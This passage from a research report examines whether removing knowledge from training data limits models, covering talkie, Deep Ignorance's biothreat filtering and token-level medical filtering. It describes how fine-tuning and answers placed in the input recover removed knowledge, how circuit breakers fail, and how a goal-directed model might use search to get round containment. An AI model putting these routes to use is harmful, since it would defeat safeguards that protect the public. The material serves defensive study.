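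Removal would be easier if general methods and facts occupied different layers, since a developer could keep one set of layers and reset the other. Lee and colleagues found that most of the benefit of their first stage was in the attention layers, and keeping the MLP layers made the model worse at web text. Jiang and colleagues found that the MLP layers helped more with ordinary language, although many researchers think these layers store facts. Because these studies disagree, a developer can't reliably tell which layers to reset.

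Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a model's abilities come from many separate circuits or from a single unified algorithm. If the circuits are separate, a developer should be able to move the relevant ones into a narrow model, but if there is a single algorithm, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be hard to build. Jiang's tests on tiny transformers fit the idea of separate circuits better, because each kind of abstract data improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others. Results from models that small may not hold for large ones.

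A developer who removes knowledge after a model has learned it also gives up the main advantage of data restriction, which is that a model can at most infer a fact it has never received. The removed knowledge may still be in the model in a form that the developer's tests miss. Abstract data might avoid this problem by teaching the component skills without the facts. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to train models entirely on synthetic patterns and then add meaning from a small, carefully chosen set of texts. Such a model would be close to Drexler's knowledge-free learner, and would probably be just as easy to broaden.

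## A model of 1930 that was taught to program

The models trained on brackets and cellular automata still had to learn English. A model that already reads well but knows nothing about one large field is therefore a cleaner test of how much missing facts limit a model. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe such a model, called talkie, which they trained only on English text from before 1931, when nobody had yet built a digital computer. They tested whether it could write Python programs after seeing a few examples, and an outside researcher later fine-tuned it to repair software.

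### Talkie and its control model

The model talkie has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text. It is small by current standards but large for a model trained only on historical text. Its training text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The researchers set the cutoff at the end of 1930 because works published up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

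They also trained a control model on FineWeb, a large collection of modern web pages. The team, which publishes its models under the account talkie-lm, reports that the two models have the same architecture and were trained with the same number of operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, each took about 2 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the number used to train the largest Evo 2 model.

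Talkie and the control perform similarly on tests of basic language understanding and handling numbers. The control does better on tests of knowledge, but the gap roughly halves when the researchers drop questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. They suspect that the mixture of subjects in the training text and poor transcription explain the rest. All the old text was on paper, and the software that converts scanned pages to text makes many mistakes. For the same amount of computation, models trained on machine-read text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

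On questions about its own period, talkie does better than the control. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, with answers from texts of the time. It compares the probabilities each model assigned to the true answer and to wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie chose correctly 44.0% of the time and the control 34.1%. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, the scores were 39.5% and 18.2%. The two models therefore differ mainly in what they have read about, as a restricted model and its control should.

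Neither is very capable. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Talkie got 55.8% right, compared with 50.8% for the largest GPT-2 (1.55 billion weights) and 77.4% for a recent model with 4 billion weights.

### Python from examples in the input

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems. Each one gives the name of a Python function and a description in English, and the model writes the rest. A program then runs the answer on test cases.

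Levine and colleagues put several randomly chosen Python functions in the input before each problem, so that talkie could see what the language looks like. They gave each model 100 attempts and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt worked. This is a generous measure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^100

p = 1%      gives 63%
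p = 0.1%    gives 10%
```

The team tested pairs of historical and web-trained models, trained with roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations, and published the results as a chart without exact figures. The web-trained models did far better, but the chart's scale ends at 25%, so even they failed on most problems. The historical models' scores rose slowly but steadily with more training. Every correct answer from a historical model was either a one-line program, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a function already in the model's input.

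The best example is a cipher. The problem shows a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and asks for a function that decodes it. The first line below comes from the problem and the second from talkie's answer:

```
encode   chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))
decode   chr(((ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))
```

In Python, `ord` turns a letter into a number, `chr` turns a number back into a letter, and `% 26` takes the remainder after division by 26, so the alphabet restarts after "z". Counting from "a" as 0, "v" is 21. Adding 5 gives 26, which leaves a remainder of 0, so "v" becomes "a". To decode "a", the second line subtracts 5 from 0 to get −5, and Python's remainder for −5 is 21, which is "v".

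Levine and colleagues think that this answer, which changes one character of the original function, suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right. The problem asks in English for a decoded string, and people had written about letter-shifting ciphers long before 1930, so talkie could have learned what decoding must do. But a model that copied the original function and made small random changes might also produce the minus sign within 100 attempts.

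One way to decide would be to count how many attempts changed the sign and how many made some other small change, such as replacing the 5 with a 6. It would also help to test a harder cipher that a model can't decode by changing a sign. For example, if encoding multiplies each letter's number by 3, decoding has to multiply by 9, because 3 × 9 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 26.

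The input was an easy way to give talkie information about Python, but a handful of functions shows only some of what the language can do and explains none of it. Levine and colleagues tried only example functions. A user or a retrieval tool could instead give talkie a programming manual, and since talkie reads English, it might learn more from that.

### Fine-tuning on software repairs

Ricardo Olmedo, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen who publishes models as ricdomolm, took the other route. In *talkie-1930-coder*, Olmedo reports fine-tuning talkie on 100,000 transcripts of software repair.

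The repair tasks come from *SWE-Smith*, a method for making practice problems automatically. It takes a working Python project, sets it up so that its tests can run, and generates hundreds or thousands of changes that make some of those tests fail. In each transcript, an AI model tries to repair one of the broken projects. It types commands to list and open files, reads the results, edits the code and runs it. Fine-tuning trained talkie to predict that model's remarks and commands. Talkie could read the results of the commands but was not trained to predict them.

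The test was a 446-problem version of SWE-bench Verified. According to SWE-bench, the full set has 500 software problems that people have checked for clear descriptions and correct tests. A model gets one attempt at each problem per run. For comparison, ricdomolm, in *talkie-web-coder*, gave the control model the same fine-tuning and test.

| Fine-tuned model | Pretraining text | Problems solved in each run | Average |
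|---|---|---|---|
| **talkie-1930-coder** | English before 1931 | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% |
| **talkie-web-coder** | Modern web pages | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% |

After fine-tuning, a model that had read nothing about computers in pretraining repaired about 20 faults per run, 78% as many as the control. ricdomolm gives no score for talkie before the fine-tuning, but given talkie's results on HumanEval, it would be surprising if it had repaired any faults then. The work was also quick, since Featherless' *ricdomolm/talkie-web-coder* (2026), a page from a company that hosts models, dates the control's fine-tuned version to 2 May 2026, no more than about a month after talkie's release.

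The control's lead is small and uncertain. It comes largely from one run in which the control solved 31 problems. The control solved 23 in each of its other two runs, and talkie also solved 23 in two runs. The averages differ by 1.27 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.7 points calculated from the spread between runs. ricdomolm also reports only one fine-tuned model of each kind, so repeating the training might change the scores.

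### About half a per cent of pretraining

ricdomolm does not give the number of tokens in the 100,000 transcripts, but there are two ways to estimate it:

```
From the training settings
  2,016 steps × 8 processors × 65,536 tokens   ≈ 1.06 billion
  1.06 billion / 260 billion                   ≈ 0.4%

From an earlier set of transcripts
  5.5 billion tokens / 400,000 transcripts     = 13,750 each
  13,750 × 100,000                             ≈ 1.38 billion
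  1.38 billion / 260 billion                   ≈ 0.5%
```

The first estimate assumes that each processor handled one full block of 65,536 tokens at every step. The second uses figures from *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025) and assumes that the newer transcripts are about as long as the older ones and that training went through them once. The two estimates rest on different assumptions and roughly agree, so the true figure is probably close to both. The eight processors would have needed about a day at 40% of their rated speed.

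This is far below the share needed by models first trained on abstract patterns, which still required 42% to 86% as much text as the control. The difference is presumably because talkie had already been trained on text.

Half a per cent is not quite the recovery ratio *c*/*C*, for two reasons. Talkie did not fully catch up, and nobody knows how many more transcripts that would take. The control also needed the fine-tuning, so both models had to learn from the transcripts how to find and repair a fault with typed commands. The experiment instead measures how much the control benefited from having been trained on modern text before the fine-tuning. The benefit was about six extra repairs per run, and part of that may be due to the transcription errors in talkie's training text.

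Training a model with random weights on the same transcripts would show how much talkie's pretraining contributed. If that model also solved 4% of the problems, neither talkie's general methods nor its knowledge of 1930 would have mattered. That result is unlikely, because by the rule of twenty tokens per weight a model of this size needs 260 billion tokens, and it would hardly learn English from the one billion in the transcripts.

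### Two low scores

A model that fails on more than 95% of the problems has not learned much software engineering, and the control is a weak standard, as Olmedo's earlier experiment shows. He fine-tuned two small Qwen 3 models on 400,000 transcripts. The model with 1.7 billion weights then solved 18.6% of the full benchmark, and the one with 4 billion solved 26.8%. The larger model had solved 4.0% before this training, about the same share as talkie solved after its own training.

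These models had four times as many transcripts as talkie, so the comparison isn't exact. But the Qwen 3 family had also trained on about 140 times as much text as talkie or its control. Extensive pretraining on modern text therefore seems to help a lot with repairing software, though the control's 260 billion tokens of web pages helped only a little.

Low scores can also hide a difference between the models. If both solve only the easiest problems, where a repair means changing a line or two, the test can't show whether the control would do much better on harder ones. Talkie recovered about 17% of the 4-billion-weight Qwen model's performance with its half a per cent, and recovering the rest could take far more. The result supports the claim that a missing skill is easy to supply, but only at a basic level. It doesn't show how much an expert level would take, and someone trying to misuse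 a model that lacks dangerous biology would want expert help.

### Lessons from a stronger model

The fine-tuning took few resources partly because the expertise in the transcripts came from earlier work by other people. In Olmedo's earlier experiment, the transcripts came from Qwen 3 Coder, a model with 30 billion weights that solves 33.2% of the full benchmark. The newer transcripts probably came from a similar source. A transcript by a skilled programmer, human or not, is also unusually good training data because it shows which file to open first and what to do when a test fails, much as the Countdown records showed when to give up on a path.

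If one company sells a narrow model while others offer general ones, anyone could easily get 100,000 lessons like these by asking a general model to write them. But someone who wanted to misuse AI would do better to use the general model itself, as with the chess network, because Qwen 3 Coder's score is about seven times talkie's. The narrow model's developer is more likely to find the lessons useful, for instance to add programming to a product that customers already use.

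If every developer removed the same dangerous field from its training data, no model could write the lessons, and a misuser would have to collect them from scientific papers or experts. This would be harder than the figure of half a per cent suggests, but talkie's case can't show how much harder. To find out, researchers could fine-tune talkie on programming textbooks and human-written code, without any transcripts from an AI model, and measure how many tokens it needs to reach the same score.

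### A missing field in a familiar world

Programming is new to talkie, but people wrote about much of what programmers rely on before 1931, including algebra, formal logic, telegraph codes, punched-card machines and how to find the fault in an engine. A bug report is also a complaint in ordinary English that something doesn't work. The fine-tuning could build on all this, just as further training on the excluded viruses could build on what Evo 2 had learned about other genomes.

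A model trained only on mathematics would have much less to build on than talkie did. It might learn Python faster, since programs resemble formal mathematics, but fixing real software often requires knowing about calendars, prices or what users expect to see. Talkie's result is therefore evidence about the mild form of data restriction, which removes one field from otherwise broad training data. The result may not be typical even of that form, since models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous biology have been more resistant to fine-tuning.

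Talkie also shows that leaving a field out of the training data does little to limit a model with goals of its own. Its training text covers more than a century of politics, crime, advertising and war, so it includes ample material on how people persuade and deceive each other, though it lacks facts about the machine Talkie runs on. The text may even include stories about machines that rebel, because *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot", appeared in English in 1923.

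### What talkie can't work out

The control can't show how much talkie might infer about the later world, so Levine and colleagues measured this another way. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and used talkie to calculate how improbable the wording of each was. The improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for several historical models, but for a modern model from Meta the improbability was about the same across all periods.

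Its answers in conversation are just as dated. The news site The Decoder reports in *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* that talkie describes a second world war as unlikely and our time as an age of steamships, railways and penny novels. These answers fit the missing-knowledge claim, because someone who had read everything in talkie's collection would have known about the Treaty of Versailles, the crash of 1929 and the physics of the atom, but could not have derived the rest of the century from them.

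### Leaks past the cutoff

Some later knowledge got in anyway, because the researchers' filter, a program that looks for words and phrases from after 1930, missed some documents. When asked about the American president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three of his laws. It dated two of them to 1935, although all three are from 1933. An earlier version with 7 billion weights already contained information about Roosevelt, and the larger version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

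Such leaks can occur when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when a modern editor adds an introduction or footnotes to an old one. Luo and colleagues found another cause while building TypewriterLM, a model with a cutoff of 1913. Catalogues may date a volume of a journal or other series by the year the series began, so a filter can let in volumes published decades later. They traced their model's knowledge of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such a volume. A smaller model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, produced the words "Digitized by Google".

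To measure leaks, Luo and colleagues asked historical models about 1,744 events and had a modern model judge the answers. They compared talkie before and after its developers trained it to hold conversations:

| | Events up to 1930 | Events after 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| **Before conversation training** | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| **After conversation training** | 53.3% | 0.9% |

These figures count any answer that gave correct information not already in the question. When the judge also required the right year, talkie scored 0.0% on later events both times, which fits its muddled dates for Roosevelt's laws.

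The measured leak is small, about nine of 1,025 later events (0.9%), but a test can miss most of what a model has learned. Conversation training raised talkie's score on events up to 1930 sixfold (first column). Some of this gain may be new knowledge, because the developers made part of the training material from old encyclopedias, but much of it was probably in the model already and the earlier version was bad at answering questions. A developer who tested a restricted model only before such training could badly underestimate what it had learned.

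Even a small leak could also contain a lot of text. If one token in 10,000 came from after 1930, talkie would have been trained on 26 million such tokens, enough for about 260 books. Some of that text could be about computers, since a scientific journal founded in 1900 may have printed programs in the 1960s. The training text could therefore have resembled Python slightly more than the 1930 cutoff implies. The successes on HumanEval were simple enough to explain without a leak, but a search of the training text for computing terms would show whether it included any writing about computers.

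Dates are also among the easiest things to filter by. Most documents have one, and a word such as "television" or "penicillin" shows that a document is late. A developer who wants to remove all knowledge of human psychology can't filter by date, and would probably miss much more.

### Other models of the past

Talkie was the largest model of its kind that its developers knew of in April 2026. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion weights and went through its 54 billion training tokens about two and a half times. Luo and colleagues also list Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion weights. Two smaller models cover mostly Victorian English and recalled almost no historical events.

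Levine and colleagues said in April that they were training a model at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it in the summer. In June, talkie-lm still listed only models with 13 billion weights, and Underwood and colleagues tested a talkie of that size for their September paper. Since the HumanEval scores of historical models have risen with training so far, testing a larger one should show whether such a model can write programs longer than one line when given Python examples in its input.

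There may be enough old text to train larger models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can expand their collection to well over a trillion tokens, which they think would support a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. By the rule of twenty tokens per weight, a trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion weights, nearly four times the size of talkie.

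## A language model trained without dangerous biology

A developer who wants a modern language model to lack dangerous biology has to find the relevant documents among hundreds of millions of others, because filtering by date, as talkie's developers did, won't work. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, then tried to restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning and through the input. Fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens did not bring the filtered models up to a control model's level. But when the researchers put the answer to a question in the input, the filtered models did almost as well as the control. Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite the experiment as support.

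### The models and the test

The researchers came from the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and releases open models. They trained several language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The first 500 billion tokens came from English web pages. The last 50 billion were used in a final stage called annealing. Half of that text came from more web pages and half from sources such as scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer collections.

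The control model trained on all of this data. The filtered models trained on what the filter left, seeing some of it twice to reach the same number of tokens. The team kept every other setting the same, so a large difference in scores almost certainly comes from the filter. Such experiments are rare outside companies because they are expensive. One training run took about five days on 128 processors, and the contract for all the runs cost $476,000.

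The team measured the missing knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions to cover facts that are harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous ones. Working with these facts instead of the dangerous ones let the researchers publish their models and most of their methods, although they withheld the documents the filter had removed.

### A word list and a classifier

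In the filter's first stage, a simple program flagged every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, had picked these terms out of about 15,000 papers that the WMDP-Bio team had labelled as relevant. The program flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% of those in the annealing stage.

Many flagged documents are harmless, so the second stage is a classifier, a small language model that estimates how likely a document is to be about the unwanted subject. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents and set it to be very cautious:

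```
fewer than two listed terms                    keep
two or more terms, probability up to 1.05%     keep
two or more terms, probability above 1.05%     remove
```

Two of the resulting models matter most. For the "strong filter" model, the team removed everything the word list had flagged, without using the classifier. For the "weak filter" model, the team did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the annealing stage, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. Despite their names, the two filters differ only for the last eleventh of the training tokens.

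Filtering added only 0.83% to the number of operations that training required, even with both stages applied to all the data. About half of that went on generating practice documents for the classifier, which a developer could reuse for the next model.

### Scores after filtering

A program can score well above chance on WMDP-Bio without using the questions. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Three larger language models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the answers. The control model, which was also given the questions, scored 52.79%.

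The researchers therefore made two harder versions of the test. One leaves out the 405 questions that all three larger models had answered correctly without being shown them. The other, a cloze test, never shows the model the four answers together. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice.

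The scores below come from the paper and from the download page for the control model, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. The "extra weak" filter removes a flagged document only if the classifier's probability is above 50%. MMLU is a general test covering 57 subjects. The last column averages it with three tests of reading and common sense.

| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | General average |
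|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| **Extra weak filter** | 38.02% | 29.37% | 44.13% | 55.83% |
| **Weak filter** | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| **Strong filter** | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |

The weak and strong filters removed nearly all of the control's lead over guessing on the cloze test, but only about half of it on the multiple-choice test. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the filtered models perform "nearly at random chance", which is accurate for the cloze test but overstates the filters' effect on the multiple-choice test. Part of the remaining lead may come from eliminating unlikely answers, which is harder to do on the cloze test. The difference between the strong and weak filters on the multiple-choice test is too small to be meaningful, because with 868 questions each score has a standard error of about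 1.6 percentage points.

The filter might also have removed documents that teach a model how to handle test questions. To check this, the researchers trained the control and the weakly filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects. Both gained about two points and the gap between them stayed at about ten, so the filtered model did know less.

General abilities hardly changed. The weak filter's apparent improvement in the general average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The control's score on that test fell from 63% to 47% during annealing, so scores on it depend heavily on details of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same experiment, EleutherAI says it was surprised that removing almost a tenth of the documents did so little harm, and concludes that developers should worry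 more about removing too little than too much.

### Fine-tuning on the missing subject

To test how long the effect lasts, the team fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio had collected on the subject, including papers they had used to write the questions. The models trained on the full set twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps.

The filtered models' scores rose but were still clearly below the control's at the end. This is striking in one respect, because the researchers had chosen almost ideal material for the test.

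For comparison, the team protected copies of the control with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that teaches the model to scramble its internal numbers when a text involves the forbidden subject. In ordinary tests, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, slightly better on multiple choice and slightly worse overall on the cloze test. A version combined with further training against attacks scored 27.42% on the multiple-choice test, lower than either filtered model, but its scores returned to the control's level after a little fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards of this kind had failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often within a few dozen.

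Circuit breaking failed even when the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject. A company that adapted such a model for its own customers could therefore remove the protection by accident. Fine-tuning on the same articles had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. This is probably because circuit breaking leaves the knowledge hidden in the weights, where fine-tuning can uncover it, while a filtered model never learned most of it and would have to be taught.

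The team also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on false biology written by a language model. This gave little extra protection and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### How much is 300 million tokens?

Set against the control's training, the fine-tuning was tiny:

```
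305 million / 550 billion  ≈  0.055%
```

This is a lower limit on the recovery ratio *c*/*C*, since the filtered models had not caught up when the test ended. The claim that missing knowledge can be supplied with little extra training would still hold at a ratio of 1%. Reaching that ratio would take 5.5 billion tokens, 18 times as many as the researchers used, so the experiment can't refute the claim. Even talkie, which learned to make simple software repairs, needed a share of its pretraining seven to nine times as large as the share used here.

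The amount of fine-tuning text also looks small compared with what the filter removed. If the removed documents were of average length, the strong filter removed about 47 billion tokens, most of them harmless, and the extra weak filter removed about 5.7 billion. By those figures, the fine-tuning returned between 0.7% and 5% of the missing text. More text would probably have closed more of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues accept this and point out that anyone with the skill and equipment to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could easily run thousands more.

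The computing was also cheap. Fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two processors, or about $100 at a rental price of $3 per processor-hour. Good text costs much more. WMDP's datasets and test questions, which also cover other fields, cost over $200,000 to make, and they contain only harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. The researchers expect that material about real dangers would be harder to assemble and that this would become the main obstacle for someone trying to misuse a model. They add that nobody knows how the effort spent on such material relates to the result.

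If they are right, a ratio that counts only tokens understates the cost of recovery, because a token of carefully chosen expert writing can cost thousands of times as much as one copied from the web. But the developer of a filtered model still has the documents that its filter removed, so it could undo the restriction for little more than the cost of computing. The only protection in that case is the developer's decision not to do so.

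### Answers placed in the input

For the second route, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers. An expert should be able to answer each question without help, and a layperson should be able to answer it easily with the abstract. Each model took the test twice, once without the abstracts ("closed-book") and once with each question's abstract in its input ("open-book").

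The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but scored almost as well as the control when given them. EleutherAI suggests that a small gap remained because the control could combine the abstracts with what it had learned in training.

An invented example shows why so little knowledge is necessary:

```
Passage     The potters of Ilm paint a blue rim on jars meant for oil.
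Question    What does a blue rim on a jar from Ilm mean?
Answer      The jar is meant for oil.
```

There is no place called Ilm, so no model can have read about its potters. To answer the question, a model has to find the relevant part of the passage and repeat it. This is the simplest form of in-context learning, and it requires no new vocabulary beyond a few names. A model can learn this skill from text on almost any subject, and the filter removed fewer than a tenth of the documents.

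Fine-tuning is a harder way to supply the same fact. It has to put thousands of facts into the weights before anyone knows which ones a question will concern. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so the model may retain little of a fact that appears in only one paper, even after training on that paper twice. In the open-book test, somebody has already found the one abstract that contains the answer and given it to the model. EleutherAI compares this to retrieval with a perfect search tool, which never returns an irrelevant or misleading document.

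Putting abstracts in the input also takes fewer tokens than fine-tuning for anyone with a limited number of questions. If each question came with one 300-token abstract, a user could ask about a million questions before the abstracts added up to the 305 million tokens used in fine-tuning.

The open-book test is still limited evidence, because reading an answer off a page is much easier than using a body of research to solve a problem that no page discusses. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with the search tool could read the documents without the model. The model makes a difference only if it can do something with the documents that the person can't, such as reconciling many papers or noticing an error in one. A model with 6.9 billion weights probably can't do much of this, but a far stronger model might, and a filter that leaves general abilities intact wouldn't remove this one.

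Circuit breaking worked better here than filtering. It impaired the models' ability to answer questions about the subject even when the prompt contained the answer, and models with both safeguards resisted a wider range of attacks than models with only one. However, a combination of attacks defeated every defence the team tested.

### When the model can search

Many language models now come with a search tool, so restricting their training data limits them only to the extent that their access to documents is also restricted. Drexler's argument already included this condition.

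A developer that runs the model on its own computers can at least partly meet the condition, because it decides which collections the tool searches. EleutherAI sees this as an advantage because the developer could let only trusted researchers search a library of sensitive papers, while everyone uses the same filtered model. An unfiltered model has the knowledge in its weights no matter who is asking, so the developer has to rely on the model's refusals or on filters around it.

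With an open-weight model, the user chooses the tools, so the developer cannot restrict them. The public's protection then depends on how hard the documents are to find. Filtering helps most with facts that are scattered, secret or hard to recognise as relevant, and least with facts that any library holds.

Restricting a search tool also means filtering its results, and that filter can make the same mistakes as one for training data. But the team's training-data filter had to process about 500 million documents, whereas a search returns perhaps ten, so the developer can afford to run a much better classifier on each result.

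For a model that pursued goals of its own, a search tool could replace the human accomplice. The filter in this experiment removed only one field, so a model that lacked a fact from that field would still know what scientific papers are and how to look things up. A developer who relies on missing knowledge to contain such a model would therefore have to filter what the search tool can retrieve as strictly as the training data.

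### What the filter missed

On a test set of about 30,000 documents, the word list flagged 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The researchers chose this balance because they preferred removing harmless documents to letting relevant ones through.

The 98% figure is probably optimistic, because most of the relevant test documents were scientific papers like those that had supplied the terms, or rewritten versions of them. A discussion in everyday words, or in a language other than English, could contain none of the terms. If the original data held 5 billion tokens on the subject, a filter that missed only 2% of them would still leave 100 million, about a third of what the team used for fine-tuning.

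The extra weak filter shows how unevenly the knowledge is spread. It removed 0.94% of the documents in the main stage, about a ninth as many as the word list alone, yet cut the control's lead on the cloze test by three-fifths. The model still scored higher on both tests than the models with stricter filters, so it must have learned relevant facts from some documents that the classifier rated as probably harmless.

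In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared six kinds of classifier for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best in their tests relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on all the data, so they tried using it only to check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. A model trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on questions about the dangerous subjects than a model trained on unfiltered data.

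The team had tested the classifiers on documents written by language models, and suspects that real web pages differ too much from those. The smaller classifier alone worked better, lowering the score from 33.7% to 30.8%. That removed a third of the model's lead over guessing, with no significant loss on general tests. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by how well it sorts test documents, and has to compare models trained with and without it.

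### Quiz questions and small models

All these scores come from multiple-choice questions or variations on them, which mainly test whether a model remembers facts. Someone with a harmful project would also need help with planning and practical problems, and the scores could overstate or understate how useful a model would be for those.

The control was also weak for its size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it got about half of the original questions right, to leave room for more runs. Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger model from Meta, scored 64.63% on the harder multiple-choice test, compared with the control's 42.97%. On the cloze test, the control's lead was only 11 points, which left little for the filter to remove. A stronger model might learn more from what a filter misses, although *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that token-level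 filtering becomes more effective with scale.

None of the models had learned to hold conversations, and learning to do so had brought out much of what talkie knew. The researchers also caution that their attacks give only a lower limit on what a determined attacker could recover. A commenter on O'Brien's summary asked whether the researchers had tried indirect questions, since a good reasoner might reconstruct a removed fact from general science. The closed-book scores suggest that these models rarely did so, but none of them was a strong reasoner.

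Removing facts may also be easier than removing attitudes. Other researchers had trained small models without toxic and harmful text, hoping to make them better behaved. When O'Brien's team attacked one of these models, it was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart, and it was easier to corrupt with examples of bad behaviour in the input. The team thinks this is because a scientific fact is precise and appears in few documents, whereas being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no particular fact. If that is right, restricting data affects what a model knows more than what it is inclined to do, and a developer can't expect it to prevent unwanted goals.

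### Filtering in released models

In 2025, several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, mentioned that they filter harmful content out of their pretraining data. OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its open-weight model that it filtered the data "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Fortune also reports hints that OpenAI did some filtering for GPT-4o, whose weights it keeps private.

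Other developers described different safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says that the company pretrained the model on a general-purpose dataset, then trained it on examples of correct refusals and added filters on user input.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) found that none of the developers that reported filtering explained precisely what they had removed, how much, by what method, or how they had checked the result. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and proposed the project, told Fortune that the companies have the resources for such work but keep their pretraining secret because of competition and copyright. Chen and colleagues give more detail about the method in Anthropic's experiment, but they present it as research and don't state that the company's products use the filter.

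Outsiders can test a released model on WMDP-Bio, but they can't tell from a low score whether the filter worked. The model may have learned the facts and then learned to refuse such questions, in which case fine-tuning could quickly restore its ability to answer. To find out which happened, outsiders would need a control model trained on the unfiltered data, or at least permission to fine-tune the released model and see how fast its score rises.

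## Removing medical text from larger and larger models

O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models at one size, so their experiment can't show whether a filter keeps working as models become more capable. A larger model learns more from each page, so a few documents that slipped past the filter might teach it a lot. It might also work out the missing facts from related subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested filtering at different model sizes by removing medical text from the training data of language models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

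The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, much as a developer might want to remove knowledge of weapons while keeping knowledge of chemistry. They trained the models on text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and used more of it for larger models.

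### Finding the medical words

O'Brien's and Chen's teams removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens, because much medical information appears in documents about something else. Only about 23% of the documents in their data contained no medical tokens. One article about growing vegetables in water, for example, mentions in passing that the method reduces the risk of salmonella. A document filter must either discard the whole article or keep the sentence about salmonella. Rathi and Radford built such a filter for comparison, and it flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

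Short passages can matter. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

They labelled the tokens in four steps:

1. Take a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal numbers into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Have another language model pick out the medical features, of which there were 600.
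2. Mark a token as medical if at least two of these features respond unusually strongly to it.
3. Extend the mark to neighbouring tokens that trigger at least one medical feature, and repeat. This catches all of "insert the catheter", where the second step might catch only "catheter".
4. Train a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens, since running the autoencoder on all the data would cost too much. The classifier reads the text in both directions, because "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program and the later words may settle which.

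The researchers then used the labels in two ways. In masking, the model reads the medical words but never trains to predict them. In removal, a placeholder also takes the place of each medical token:

```
Original   Before lunch she had to insert the catheter and call a taxi.
Removal    Before lunch she had to ___ ___ ___ and call a taxi.
```

Masking keeps the text readable, but the model may still learn something about the medical words from seeing them. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

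### Compute slowdown

To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford trained a filtered model and recorded its loss on medical text. They then estimated, from a series of unfiltered models, how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is the ratio of the two amounts:

```
            computing used to train the filtered model
slowdown = ---------------------------------------------------------
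            computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss
```

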